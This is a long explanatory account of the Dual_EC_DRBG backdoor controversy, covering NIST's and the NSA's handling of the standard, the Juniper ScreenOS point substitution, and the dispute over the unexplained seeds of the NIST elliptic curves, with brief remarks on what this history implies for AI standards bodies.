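Brown later said he had wanted to make the possibility of a backdoor public, "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in his 2006 paper. When others publicized it more widely, he expected X9 and NIST to withdraw the standard points. A patent application is a poor way to warn people, and Brown and Vanstone apparently did not report the attack to the committee they sat on. According to Kelsey, the committee heard of it anyway in 2005 from Niels Ferguson of Microsoft, two years before Ferguson and Dan Shumow presented it in public.

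### The rule on certification

The NSA gave the committee three answers to this report, as Kelsey later summarised them. It had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used these points to be eligible for federal validation. And it thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

NIST followed this advice. It added an appendix to its draft explaining how to generate new points verifiably at random, but the appendix also advised readers to use the supplied ones to avoid "potentially weak points". Elsewhere, the standard required any product that needed federal certification to use the supplied points. That rule was already in the June 2004 draft of X9.82, and nobody changed it when the appendix was added.

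A manufacturer that used its own points to protect its customers therefore could not get that generator the certificate that federal buyers required. NIST told the reviewers in 2014 that it knew of nobody who had ever asked for validation of different points.

Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and one of the reviewers, considered the argument about existing devices very weak. Two phones need the same cipher to communicate, but they can generate their random numbers in different ways. NIST could have certified the NSA's points for the NSA's devices and other points for everyone else without breaking anything. Felten also noticed a double standard, since NIST demanded proof of random origin for any alternative points but not for the ones it recommended. He suggested NIST could have settled the matter by choosing new points in a public ceremony.

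### The bias papers

NIST published its own draft, with nearly the same text as X9.82, in December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. In March, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, submitted a paper showing that the output was more biased than Johnson's workshop slides had indicated. He called the practical impact modest but argued that nobody should accept such a flaw in a generator based on number theory, since the mathematics is supposed to justify its slowness. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, improved the attack and concluded from experiments that the generator was insecure.

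Both papers missed the comment deadline, but NIST had not been enforcing it. Journalists later obtained late comments, dated 3 February and 31 March, that NIST had considered, and NIST was still editing the text in May. It published the standard in June without correcting the bias. Felten reports that the NSA said no fix was needed and that NIST accepted this.

The obvious fix for the bias was to drop more bits from each output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. Felten and Preneel both suggest that this may be why the NSA resisted the change. Gjøsteen, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko did not mention a trapdoor, so NIST could treat the bias as a small statistical flaw. But NIST had received two separate complaints, and dropping more bits would have addressed both.

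### The public warning and NIST's reply

Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 reached cryptographers, and a wider public heard about the problem that November, when the security writer Bruce Schneier published an essay in *Wired*. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. He did not claim to know who had the secret number, which might be held by the NSA, one of its employees acting alone, somebody at NIST or ANSI, or nobody.

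He was also puzzled that the NSA insisted on the generator. It seemed too obvious to be a trapdoor and too slow for anyone to choose willingly. He saw no compatibility reason either, since swapping one generator for another is easy.

NIST wrote back to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and would therefore not withdraw the algorithm. (Felten quotes slightly different wording from the released files, with the same conclusion.) The X9 group discussed the matter again and left its standard unchanged.

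The letter was a poor answer because NIST would have had no such evidence whether or not the NSA held the trapdoor. Preneel called the reply evasive and thought NIST should have found out who generated the points and told the public. Kelsey had asked almost the same question three years earlier and had received an answer by email.

NIST staff came to a similar view. They told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed there was a trapdoor, when the better question was whether NIST ought to standardise anything that might contain one.

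### Why companies went on using it

Dual_EC_DRBG remained in commercial products after 2007, although academic cryptographers considered it dead by the end of that year. NIST's validation records list it in dozens of commercial products, and NIST told the reviewers that more than 50 validated modules included it. These counts don't establish how many people relied on it, since a module can include a generator that no customer switches on.

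RSA Security's BSAFE library used Dual_EC_DRBG by default. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the preferred or default method in BSAFE (quoted by Bernstein and colleagues). RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator into its products. If the report is right, it partly solves Schneier's puzzle about speed, because many engineers accept a library's default without comparing the four generators and ruling out the slowest.

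Extended Random was one of four proposals between 2006 and 2010 that would have made TLS connections reveal more random data. Eric Rescorla, an independent consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA wrote it in 2008 with funding from the Department of Defense. It would speed up the attack on the smallest version of Dual_EC_DRBG and could also expose the two larger versions. Those versions produce output blocks of 46 and 63 bytes, but a normal connection reveals only 28 bytes. That leaves too many missing bits to guess, so the trapdoor is of little use in the larger versions without such an extension.

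The official reason was that each side's public random value should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues say that cryptographers don't commonly use the phrase and that the proposal doesn't define it. A server could generate a billion billion values of the existing length with less than a 1 in 10^31 chance of repeating one. None of the four proposals became a standard. A survey of web traffic published in 2012 found that software requested Extended Random in about one in 77,000 connections.

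The weak justification and the convenient effect make Extended Random suspicious, but the proposal was public and carried an NSA employee's name. It may have been written to comply with a departmental rule about lengths.

### The disclosures of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One described a programme called "SIGINT Enabling" (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications). Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technologies.

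The *Times* went further, writing that classified NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in a 2006 standard. It also wrote that the agency had privately called its effort to push the standard internationally "a challenge in finesse". The first article did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but the description fitted no other standard, and the paper named it a few days later.

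Within five days, NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. NIST (2014) announced the following April that it had removed the algorithm from its draft. The final version, with the remaining three generators, appeared in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. The mathematics had not changed in that time, and NIST acted because of evidence about the contributor's intentions.

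### How strong the evidence is

The main claims about the NSA's role rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA supplied the generator and its points | Statements by NIST staff | Documented |
| The NSA opposed generating Q openly | Johnson's 2004 email | Documented, by one participant |
| NIST knew in 2005 that a trapdoor was possible | NIST's account to the reviewers | Documented |
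| The NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | Leaked document, published in part | Documented |
| The NSA built this weakness on purpose | Reporters' description of classified memos | Reported |
| The NSA paid RSA to make the generator its default | Reuters | Reported |
| The NSA kept the secret number | The origin of Q and the NSA's conduct | Inferred |
| The NSA used it to read traffic | Suggestions in news stories | Inferred, on little evidence |

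The inference that the NSA kept the private key is stronger than it may look. If Johnson's description of Q was accurate, somebody at the NSA had the key when they computed Q, and the remaining innocent explanation is that they destroyed it. But if the agency had destroyed it, it would have lost nothing by letting NIST certify other points, and it could have offered new ones, generated openly, when the question came up in 2005. Still, nobody outside the agency has seen the key, and people who already suspect a design tend to read every odd decision in its history as a clue.

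The experts on the review disagreed about what the record showed. Ronald Rivest of MIT, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, thought it "almost certain" that the standard contained a backdoor for the NSA. Felten judged a trapdoor "highly likely" and believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Preneel blamed NIST for negligence but could not tell whether it had been complicit. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt by either agency to undermine the algorithm. They had limited evidence. The NSA was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release, and it sent nobody to the main meeting when NIST asked whether it would attend.

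### The NSA's account

In the same May 2014 talk, Richard George, the former NSA technical director who challenged critics to try the attack, said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and so needed it in the standard. He recalled telling the standard's authors that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow," and that they could let anyone else use any other parameters as long as the NSA's stayed in. He has also maintained that the agency generated the points randomly.

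Kelsey's notes support parts of George's account. They record the NSA asking for validation of existing devices and accepting that others might generate their own points. But the certification rule removed most of the freedom George described, and if the NSA paid RSA to make the generator a default, it must have wanted others to use it. Generating Q randomly doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because a Q computed from a random private key is also random.

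Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, came closest to an apology in early 2015, when he wrote in a mathematical journal that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the potential for a trapdoor, and that its failure to do so was "regrettable". With this he conceded a mistake in how the NSA behaved after the discovery, but he neither admitted nor denied that the agency had planted a trapdoor.

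### NIST's reforms

Kelsey gave four reasons for the failure. NIST relied on the NSA for knowledge it lacked. The small group of editors played down outside criticism. The generator had a champion on the committee who wanted existing devices to comply. Record-keeping was so loose that people kept raising the same concerns without anyone settling them. Felten added that such committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal from one determined member if it seems harmless. NIST then carried too much of X9's compromise into a standard on which it was supposed to use its own judgment.

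Kelsey described the remedies at a conference in early 2015. NIST would list every co-author, including those from the NSA, and identify each NSA contribution. It would consider algorithms designed by the NSA only after public review and analysis. It would publish comments and answer every one, keep proper project records, and hire more cryptographers. NIST had a handful of cryptographers, and Rivest had proposed a team of about 40.

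Some reviewers wanted more than this. Rivest thought NIST should ask the NSA whether it knew anything that would make any other current standard unacceptable if everyone knew it. If the NSA refused to answer, he thought NIST should treat the refusal as grounds for replacing whatever the NSA had significantly influenced. Ellen Richey of Visa suggested excluding contributors with a conflict of interest from final decisions on their own contributions. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA.

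Kelsey told the conference that new procedures might help prevent a repetition, but "mostly they're not enough". He put more hope in a change of culture, independent expertise and a recognition that well-funded attackers may sit on standards committees. He seems right, since NIST had already been alerted to the problem several times under the old procedures. Better record-keeping would mainly have documented more clearly that NIST followed the NSA's advice.

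NIST kept its position after the scandal. Some governments and companies had wanted to stop depending on a US agency, but Kostyuk and Landau found in 2022 that no credible alternative had emerged and that none of the European or private bodies they considered could take NIST's place. NIST went on to lead the work on ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Kostyuk and Landau attribute its continued leadership to its response to the failure, some fifteen years of earlier cooperation with academic cryptographers, and the lack of competitors. It is hard to tell from the outcome how much was due to renewed trust and how much to the lack of an alternative.

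### Whether an international body would be safer

When NIST took on a role in AI safety, some people online recalled this history. One suggested that international groups should write the criteria for AI, because a spy agency can subvert its own country's standards body.

The ISO episode counts against this as a general remedy. ISO was an international body whose own draft left out the generator, yet it was the first of the three to publish Dual_EC_DRBG as a standard. One national delegation with a long, finished text was enough to bring that about. Bernstein and colleagues don't report any delegation asking where P and Q came from. Each country could reasonably assume that experts had already scrutinized a document from the American banking committee, while NIST's editors were relying on the NSA for that scrutiny.

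Other governments had a motive to look for an American trapdoor that NIST, as a US agency, lacked. A standards body that includes rivals can make use of such motives, but only if its members are able to act on them. At ISO, a contributor with far more expertise than most of the delegates gave them 153 pages containing unexplained constants, and the independent researchers who might have helped were not taking part. A committee of rival governments writing a shared world model for AI could easily end up in the same position, working from one delegation's draft with few members able to check its numbers.

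## The Juniper firewalls, where someone else replaced the trapdoor

In 2015 Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, discovered that intruders had changed the point Q in its copy of Dual_EC_DRBG. The affected products were NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks (VPNs) to encrypt traffic crossing the public internet between, say, two offices. Customers included US government agencies.

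### The announcement of December 2015

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015) listed two vulnerabilities. One let an attacker log in as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN connections. Juniper had no reports of attacks, but it conceded in its technical advisory that nobody could detect whether anyone had used the second vulnerability.

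The company gave few details, so outside researchers compared the repaired software with earlier versions. The first vulnerability was a secret password written into the code. For the second, the intruders had only replaced some constants: the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answers in the generator's self-test, which would otherwise have failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that this second vulnerability didn't seem to involve any unauthorised code.

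This was puzzling, because Juniper had said in 2013 that its use of the generator was safe. In a statement reproduced by the vulnerability-tracking centre CERT/CC (2013), Juniper said that ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of NIST's and passed the output through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. X9.31 scrambles its input with a cipher, so an eavesdropper would never see the raw output that the state recovery attack needs. If the statement had been accurate, a new Q would have been useless to the intruders.

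### Why the second generator never ran

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) worked out what had happened by examining dozens of ScreenOS versions covering nearly a decade. They had no access to Juniper's source code, so they translated the machine code back into a readable form. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2014 attacks on TLS libraries.

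In ScreenOS 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008, the software apparently should have handled a request for random bytes like this:

1. Set a counter to 0.
2. Write 32 bytes of Dual_EC_DRBG output into a block of memory, and copy them into X9.31 as its seed and key.
3. Run X9.31 repeatedly, overwriting the block 8 bytes at a time, until the counter passes 31.
4. Hand over the contents of the block.

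The routine that carried out step 2 used the same counter for its own copying and left it at 32. The loop in step 3 therefore never ran, and the software returned the raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. In version 6.1 the counter had been a local variable, which other routines can't change, but in 6.2 it was a global variable shared by the two routines.

Security researcher Willem Pinckaers was the first to point out the error publicly. Several experienced researchers had already studied the routine, knowing that it probably contained a bug, and missed it. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for federal certification also failed to notice that X9.31, the generator it was certifying, never ran.

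### Five changes in one release

When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other a random value, called a nonce, normally without encrypting it. Checkoway and colleagues found that Juniper had changed the handling of nonces in the same release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG:

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of X9.31's seed | Noise gathered by the system | Dual_EC_DRBG | A trapdoor becomes possible |
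| Reseeding | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | The faulty routine runs every time |
| Loop counter | Local | Global | X9.31 never runs |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | An eavesdropper sees a full block of output |
| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | A connection can reveal its own key |

The Shumow-Ferguson attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes from a single block of output. A 20-byte nonce would have left the attacker 96 bits to guess, but a 32-byte nonce is just long enough for the attack to work. The VPN standard allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and an internet-wide scan found that most devices used 20. The researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage in using a longer one.

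As far as Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all five changes. Most of the changes could have an ordinary explanation. X9.31 takes an 8-byte seed and a 24-byte key, so 32 bytes was a convenient amount to generate at once. In an earlier draft, *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, the researchers measured Dual_EC_DRBG as about 125 times slower than X9.31, which would be a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. They could not explain the change to the counter. It could easily have been a careless mistake, and nobody can establish the programmer's intentions from the firmware.

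### Decrypting a single connection

To read a VPN connection, as with TLS, the attacker needs the secret number used to derive the encryption key. If the device generates this number before the nonce, the attacker can use the nonce to get only the keys of later connections, because a recovered state reveals only later numbers. That still helps someone who can watch all of a device's traffic, but not someone near a single user, who may see only one connection.

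ScreenOS puts the key material into its messages before the nonce, which suggests that it generates them in that order. But version 6.2 took both from queues of values it had prepared earlier, and it filled the nonce queue first. In a simple configuration, the first four values after start-up become nonces and the next two become secret numbers. The first connection uses value 1 as its nonce and value 5 as its secret number, so an eavesdropper who sees the nonce can compute the secret number. Without the nonce queue, no connection would have exposed its own key.

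To test this, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and replaced Q with a point for which they knew the trapdoor. They also had to change the self-test answers, as the intruders had, and a simple checksum. They set up the device to accept three common types of VPN connection, recorded one of each, and decrypted each recording using only the data packets from that connection.

The attack does not work against every connection. A busy device can run out of prepared nonces and may then generate a nonce after the secret number. One mode of the older VPN protocol, IKEv1, encrypts the nonces. Another mixes a password shared by both sides into the encryption key. The researchers knew the password in their test, but a real attacker would have to guess it, which is feasible only if it is weak. The newer protocol, IKEv2, doesn't mix the password into the key, so it is easier to attack.

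Whether anybody knew the trapdoor for Juniper's original Q is still unknown, because Juniper has never explained how it generated that point.

### The "nobody but us" argument

An agency that both spies on foreign networks and protects its own country's takes a risk when it keeps an ordinary software flaw secret for its own use, because a rival may find the same flaw and use it against the agency's own side. A backdoor that only the agency can open seems to avoid this risk. The NSA calls such a capability NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post written two days after the announcement, describes NOBUS access as the main purpose of Dual_EC_DRBG and the reason for its slow, clumsy design.

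Applied to Dual_EC_DRBG, the argument is that rivals can't compute the secret number d and an intelligence agency can keep it to itself, so the product would be as safe as any other against everyone but the agency. The mathematical claim, that rivals can't compute d, is sound as far as anyone knows.

The intruders at Juniper installed a new Q, presumably made from a secret number of their own, so they did not need to compute or steal the old d. The argument had depended on an unstated assumption that nobody else could change the constants. Anyone who knew the old d lost access to devices running the altered versions, the first of which Juniper released in August 2012. The intruders could read the traffic instead for more than three years.

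The substitution was also nearly impossible to notice from outside, since tests of the output can't tell one such Q from another. The draft paper describes a separate bug that stopped the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce from ever being zero. An eavesdropper could use it to recognise a ScreenOS device after several hundred connections, but not to detect the substitution, because the bug was there with both versions of Q.

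Juniper Networks (2020) disputed that the generator was to blame, telling Senator Ron Wyden in a July 2020 letter that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided by the use of Dual_EC_DRBG". This is probably true of how the intruders got in. Someone who can edit a company's source code can add other backdoors, such as the secret password, which first appeared in a version from April 2013 and also went unnoticed until 2015. But using a password requires logging in, which leaves a record unless the intruder deletes it. With the new Q, the intruders could decrypt traffic without connecting to the device. Checkoway and colleagues add that building such a capability into a product without one normally takes much larger code changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice.

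It is also possible that nobody ever knew d for Juniper's original Q. In that case, Juniper had no "nobody but us" backdoor for the intruders to take over, but the design was still dangerous because it left room for one.

Juniper's first repair, in December 2015, restored the original Q and kept Dual_EC_DRBG, so anyone who knew the old d regained access. In January, Worrall (2016) defended the update in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, but acknowledged "issues" with X9.31 and promised to replace both generators. Juniper released another update in April to fix its encryption methods, according to CISA's *Juniper Releases Update for ScreenOS* (2016).

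The NSA also seems to have become more cautious about assuming that only it can use a backdoor. Three former intelligence officials told Reuters, in a 2020 report carried by Claims Journal, that the agency must now weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor and arrange for some kind of warning in case adversaries discover and manipulate it. The agency would not need such a rule if it could rely on a backdoor of this kind to stay exclusive.

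### Who changed the point

Juniper has never publicly named the intruders. Sixteen members of Congress wrote to the company in June 2020 to ask what its investigation had found (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*). In its July reply, Juniper said the intrusions were "believed" to be the work of "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". It confirmed that the attacker had been able to review and change the ScreenOS source code, and said it had hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the FBI.

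Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded the Chinese government was responsible, but declined to describe the evidence. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) named APT 5, a group it linked to the Chinese government, based on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen. According to this account, Juniper noticed in 2012 that hackers had stolen ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, but did not realize that they returned soon afterwards and altered the code on a server where the company prepared new versions.

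China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence. The attribution is plausible and the internal document strengthens it, but nobody has published the technical evidence. Both reports rely on two unnamed people, who may be the same two. Bloomberg's account also dates the secret password to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in firmware from 2013.

### Who asked for the generator

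There is better evidence about why Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG. The company told members of Congress that it had added the generator "at the request of a customer", according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, but it refused to identify the customer. Bloomberg, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, identified it as the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. They said that the department had made its use a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew some experts considered the generator a backdoor. The department would not discuss its relationship with Juniper.

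Some of this is still hard to explain. A customer who wanted a federally approved generator would normally want it certified, but according to the draft paper, Juniper never sought certification for Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper could not have obtained it with its own Q under the rules of the time.

In January 2021, Wyden, Lynch and eight other Democratic lawmakers asked the NSA whether it had requested different values of P and Q from Juniper. FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021) reports that they also asked whether the agency had known of a backdoor when NIST certified the algorithm. Later that year, Wyden said the NSA had refused to answer his questions. NSA officials had told his staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report, which the agency later said it could not find.

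### Control over copies of a standard

The intruders altered one manufacturer's product and left the published standard alone. To take over the NSA's own Q everywhere, they would have had to change it in every product, and anyone could have exposed the change by comparing a product's constants with NIST's document. That check would not have helped NetScreen customers, because Juniper's Q had differed from NIST's since 2008. The case does show that a party that plants a flaw in a shared standard can't keep control of it in other people's copies. Anyone who can edit a copy can take over the flaw there, and the product will behave as it did before.

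## Distrust of the NIST elliptic curves

The NSA also supplied P-256, the elliptic curve used by the smallest version of Dual_EC_DRBG. It made P-256 and related curves in about 1997 (the P stands for "prime" and is unrelated to the generator's point P). The curves matter far more than the generator ever did, since P-256 and P-384 protect the certificates of much of the web. After the disclosures of 2013, people asked whether the NSA had rigged the curves too. Nobody has found evidence that it did, but the published record is not enough to rule it out.

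### How the NSA made the curves

In the mid-1990s several standards bodies were drafting rules for elliptic curve cryptography, and some of their members worried about weak curves. In 1997 the public learned of a method that computes discrete logarithms very quickly on one rare kind of curve. Such curves are easy to recognise and avoid, but the method made people wonder what other attacks mathematicians had yet to find. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recount that X9, the American banking committee, therefore decided to include some randomly generated curves, which are unlikely to belong to any special class.

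A curve is usable only if one knows how many points it has. Koblitz and Menezes write that counting them was "a formidable challenge" in 1997 and that an NSA representative on the committee offered to provide suitable curves. The committee may have needed less help than it thought. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024) cites a 1998 paper that reports processing 3,569 curves of nearly the same size in 52 hours on one ordinary PC.

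P-256 consists of the solutions of y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a fixed prime just below 2^256. Efficiency dictated the shape of the prime and the number −3, which left only b to choose. To stop the NSA from simply picking a b that it liked, the committee devised this procedure:

1. Choose a seed, a number of at least 160 bits.
2. Put the seed through the hash function SHA-1 and compute b from the result by a fixed formula.
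3. Count the points on the curve. If the number isn't prime, go back and try another seed. (Roughly one curve in 200 passes.)
4. Publish the seed with the curve.

Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the NSA, supplied the seeds. Anyone can quickly hash a published seed with SHA-1 and confirm that the coefficient b came from it. Because SHA-1 is hard to reverse, the NSA could not have chosen a curve first and then found a seed that produced it. The committee's 1999 standard claimed that this check proved the parameters "were indeed generated at random".

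But the check doesn't show where the seed came from, or how many others the NSA tried and threw away. The cryptographer Michael Scott made this objection in 1999, soon after NIST announced the curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, he wrote, the agency could generate a million seeds and submit one that produced a weak curve. Scott would have preferred a seed taken from the digits of pi, and asked about the agency, "Do they want to be distrusted?" NIST still put the curves into its signature standard in 2000. The seed for P-256 is an unexplained string of 40 hexadecimal digits that begins C49D3608.

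### How the suspicion differs from the case against Dual_EC_DRBG

In both cases the NSA supplied a constant without saying how it had chosen it. The mathematics is very different.

| | Points of Dual_EC_DRBG | Seed of P-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Known way to plant a weakness | Compute one point from the other with a secret number | None |
| What the NSA would have needed | One multiplication | A secret class of weak curves, and a search for a seed that leads to one |
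| Who could exploit the weakness | Whoever holds the secret number | Probably anyone who discovers the same class |
| Evidence of intent | The NSA's conduct and reports of leaked memos | None known |

If the NIST curves belonged to a weak class, Russian or Chinese mathematicians could discover this as well as American ones. From 2005 the NSA recommended P-256 for US government information classified Secret and P-384 for Top Secret. Koblitz and Menezes consider it far-fetched that the agency would have risked those secrets by assuming that nobody else would find the flaw for decades. They add that the NSA's defensive branch made the curves in the 1990s, before power within the agency shifted towards its eavesdroppers after September 2001.

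The argument from dates is weaker than the one from motive, because outsiders know little about what the NSA was willing to do in 1997. One episode from that decade supports both trust and suspicion. The NSA proposed a hash function in 1993 and changed it slightly two years later without explanation. About ten years after that, academics found fast attacks on the original that the altered version, SHA-1, resisted. The agency had probably known of the problem and fixed it, so an unexplained choice can be protective. But that would also mean the agency was about a decade ahead of everyone else.

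Bruce Schneier, who had warned against Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, was among those who lost confidence in the curves. Koblitz and Menezes report that he suggested the NSA's long promotion of elliptic curves might be reason enough to stop using them, and that he said these systems have "constants that the NSA influences when they can". Bernstein and Lange made a narrower complaint on SafeCurves, a website they announced in October 2013. They wanted curves to be "rigid", meaning that the published rules for generating a curve leave the designer little freedom, and they classed the NIST curves as "manipulatable" because of their large unexplained seeds.

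### Could a weak class have stayed hidden?

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes defend the curves with a calculation. The NSA could only search for a weak curve by trying seeds, so weak curves would have to be common enough to find by chance. They suppose that the agency could break one in 2^40 (about a trillion) of the curves that everyone else considers strong. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a weakness that affects one in a billion curves, and the last row assumes the speed of the 1998 software.

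| | One in a trillion | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Curves for a given 256-bit prime | 2^257 | 2^257 |
| Share with a prime number of points | 2^-8 | 2^-8 |
| Share of those that are weak | 2^-40 | 2^-30 |
| Seeds to try | 2^48 | 2^38 |
| Weak curves in existence | 2^209 | 2^219 |
| Time on a single PC of 1998 | More than 400 million years | About 450,000 years |

In Koblitz and Menezes's example, the NSA would have known of 2^209 weak curves in 1997, and academics would still not have noticed any of them. Koblitz and Menezes find this highly unlikely. The last row strengthens their case, because the class of weak curves has to be larger if the NSA could try fewer seeds. Half a million PCs running for a year could have completed the one-in-a-billion search, but would not have come close to completing the search in their example.

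Bernstein and Lange deny that the size of a weak class of curves has much to do with whether mathematicians find it. Mathematicians find weak curves by studying possible methods of attack, they write, "not by Geiger counters", and the classes already known range from very rare to very common. They also doubt that many people are looking, because the researchers with the right knowledge have mostly moved on to other topics. A contributor to the 2015 mailing-list thread *Abandoning ECC* noted that curves in use have special features, such as primes of a convenient shape, so an attack might work on them without threatening elliptic curves in general.

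Bernstein and Lange also found a way to make do with a much smaller class. It relies on isogenies, which are maps between curves. If two curves have the same number of points, there is an isogeny between them, and someone who can compute it can move a discrete logarithm problem from one to the other. The NSA could have proceeded as follows:

1. Hash a large number of seeds into ordinary-looking curves, and count the points on each.
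2. Generate a large number of curves from the weak class, and count their points too.
3. Look for an ordinary curve and a weak one with the same prime number of points.
4. Explore the curves linked to each of the two until the searches meet, which gives the isogeny.
5. Publish the ordinary curve with its seed, and break it by way of the weak one.

The number of points could be any of about 2^122 primes, so two lists of 2^61 curves each would likely contain a match. A class of 2^61 weak curves would therefore be enough, which is far fewer than 2^209.

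In a 2018 update to their paper, Koblitz and Menezes accepted the criticism that they had overstated the technical difficulty. But they estimated that the procedure needed at least 2^86 bit operations, which "almost certainly was beyond the NSA's capacity in 1997". In response, Bernstein and Lange calculated that half a million Intel chips from 1997 could have done the work in twelve months for a few hundred million dollars, about a tenth of the NSA's estimated annual budget.

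That price, however, covers only a minimum amount of computation. The procedure requires examining about 2^70 curves, so 2^86 operations would allow only about 65,000 per curve. A PC of the time, performing trillions of operations per second, took most of a minute to process one. Shortcuts would reject most curves early, and Bernstein and Lange expect that more work on the details would lower the cost further. Still, nobody has demonstrated the whole procedure at anything near that price.

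The dispute about computing power doesn't settle the main question of whether the NSA knew of a weak class of curves. Nobody has published a new weak class for curves of this type since 1997. That is fairly good evidence that the NIST curves are sound, and it gets stronger with every year without one. But it doesn't prove that the designer had no choice over the curves, and a better procedure could have come close to proving that.

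### Where the seeds came from

The seeds most likely came from an office joke. Bernstein and Lange had written a paper with others about a fictional curve designer called Jerry, and in July 2014 Solinas sent Bernstein a friendly email with the subject "Greetings from evil Jerry". When Bernstein asked where the seeds had come from, Solinas replied that his team had hashed a humorous message, probably with SHA-1, but that he could remember neither the exact message nor the method. "Too bad," he wrote, since they could otherwise "prove our innocence by disclosing the details".

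The next year Solinas added that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule", and probably included a counter. His colleague Bob Reiter had written the code and didn't remember the message either. They could find no archives from the time. "We really didn't think it would ever matter," he wrote. Bernstein and Lange published the emails in 2024. They had tried many such messages on their own computers and given up.

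Solinas died in early 2023. That autumn, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the lost messages in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. With contributions from others, the reward came to $12,288, half for the first message and half for the full set of five, one per P-curve. It triples if the winner gives it to charity. Valsorda reprints another person's recollection that Solinas had used a phrase like "Jerry deserves a raise." and lost it when his computer was replaced or upgraded. Developers of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum later raised extra money for the P-256 message, according to *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*.

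A computer can quickly hash billions of phrases, but a guess has to be exact, because a missing full stop or an extra zero in the counter gives a completely different hash. Valsorda had announced no winner by July 2026, and there is no public report that anyone has recovered a message.

People disagree about what a recovery would prove. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that after it, "nobody serious is going to take the seed provenance concerns seriously anymore". Bernstein and Lange think it would be no evidence of innocence. With 20 people in the office, there are 1,330 ways to pick two or three names. Combining these with the possible wordings, punctuation and counters gives well over a billion plausible joke messages, which a dishonest designer could search as easily as random numbers.

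They are right about the logic, but "no evidence" goes too far. A very simple message with a low counter would leave little room for a search, because few messages are that simple, while an elaborate message would leave plenty. Valsorda expects a counter below 1,175 for P-256. Finding either kind of message would also confirm that Solinas was telling the truth, though it would contradict the standards that describe the seeds as random.

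Valsorda trusts the curves. He finds the argument of Koblitz and Menezes convincing, and he is also reassured that the design of Dual_EC_DRBG looked suspicious at once, which suggests to him that the NSA is "kinda bad at backdoors". This second reason is only mildly reassuring, since the evidence can't include backdoors that nobody noticed.

If the story is true, the NSA could have avoided decades of suspicion by keeping a record of one line of text. Honest contributors to a shared AI world model could face similar suspicion if they can't explain, years later, where a failure rate came from.

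### The move to Curve25519

In 2005 Brainpool, a largely German group, criticised the NIST curves' unexplained seeds and published its own curves, with seeds taken from pi and e. Bernstein's 2006 alternative, Curve25519, was more successful. Its equation is y² = x³ + 486662x² + x modulo 2^255 − 19. Bernstein chose small constants because they make the arithmetic fast, and he stated the requirements that led to them. Those requirements left him some choice, though far less than an unexplained seed would have.

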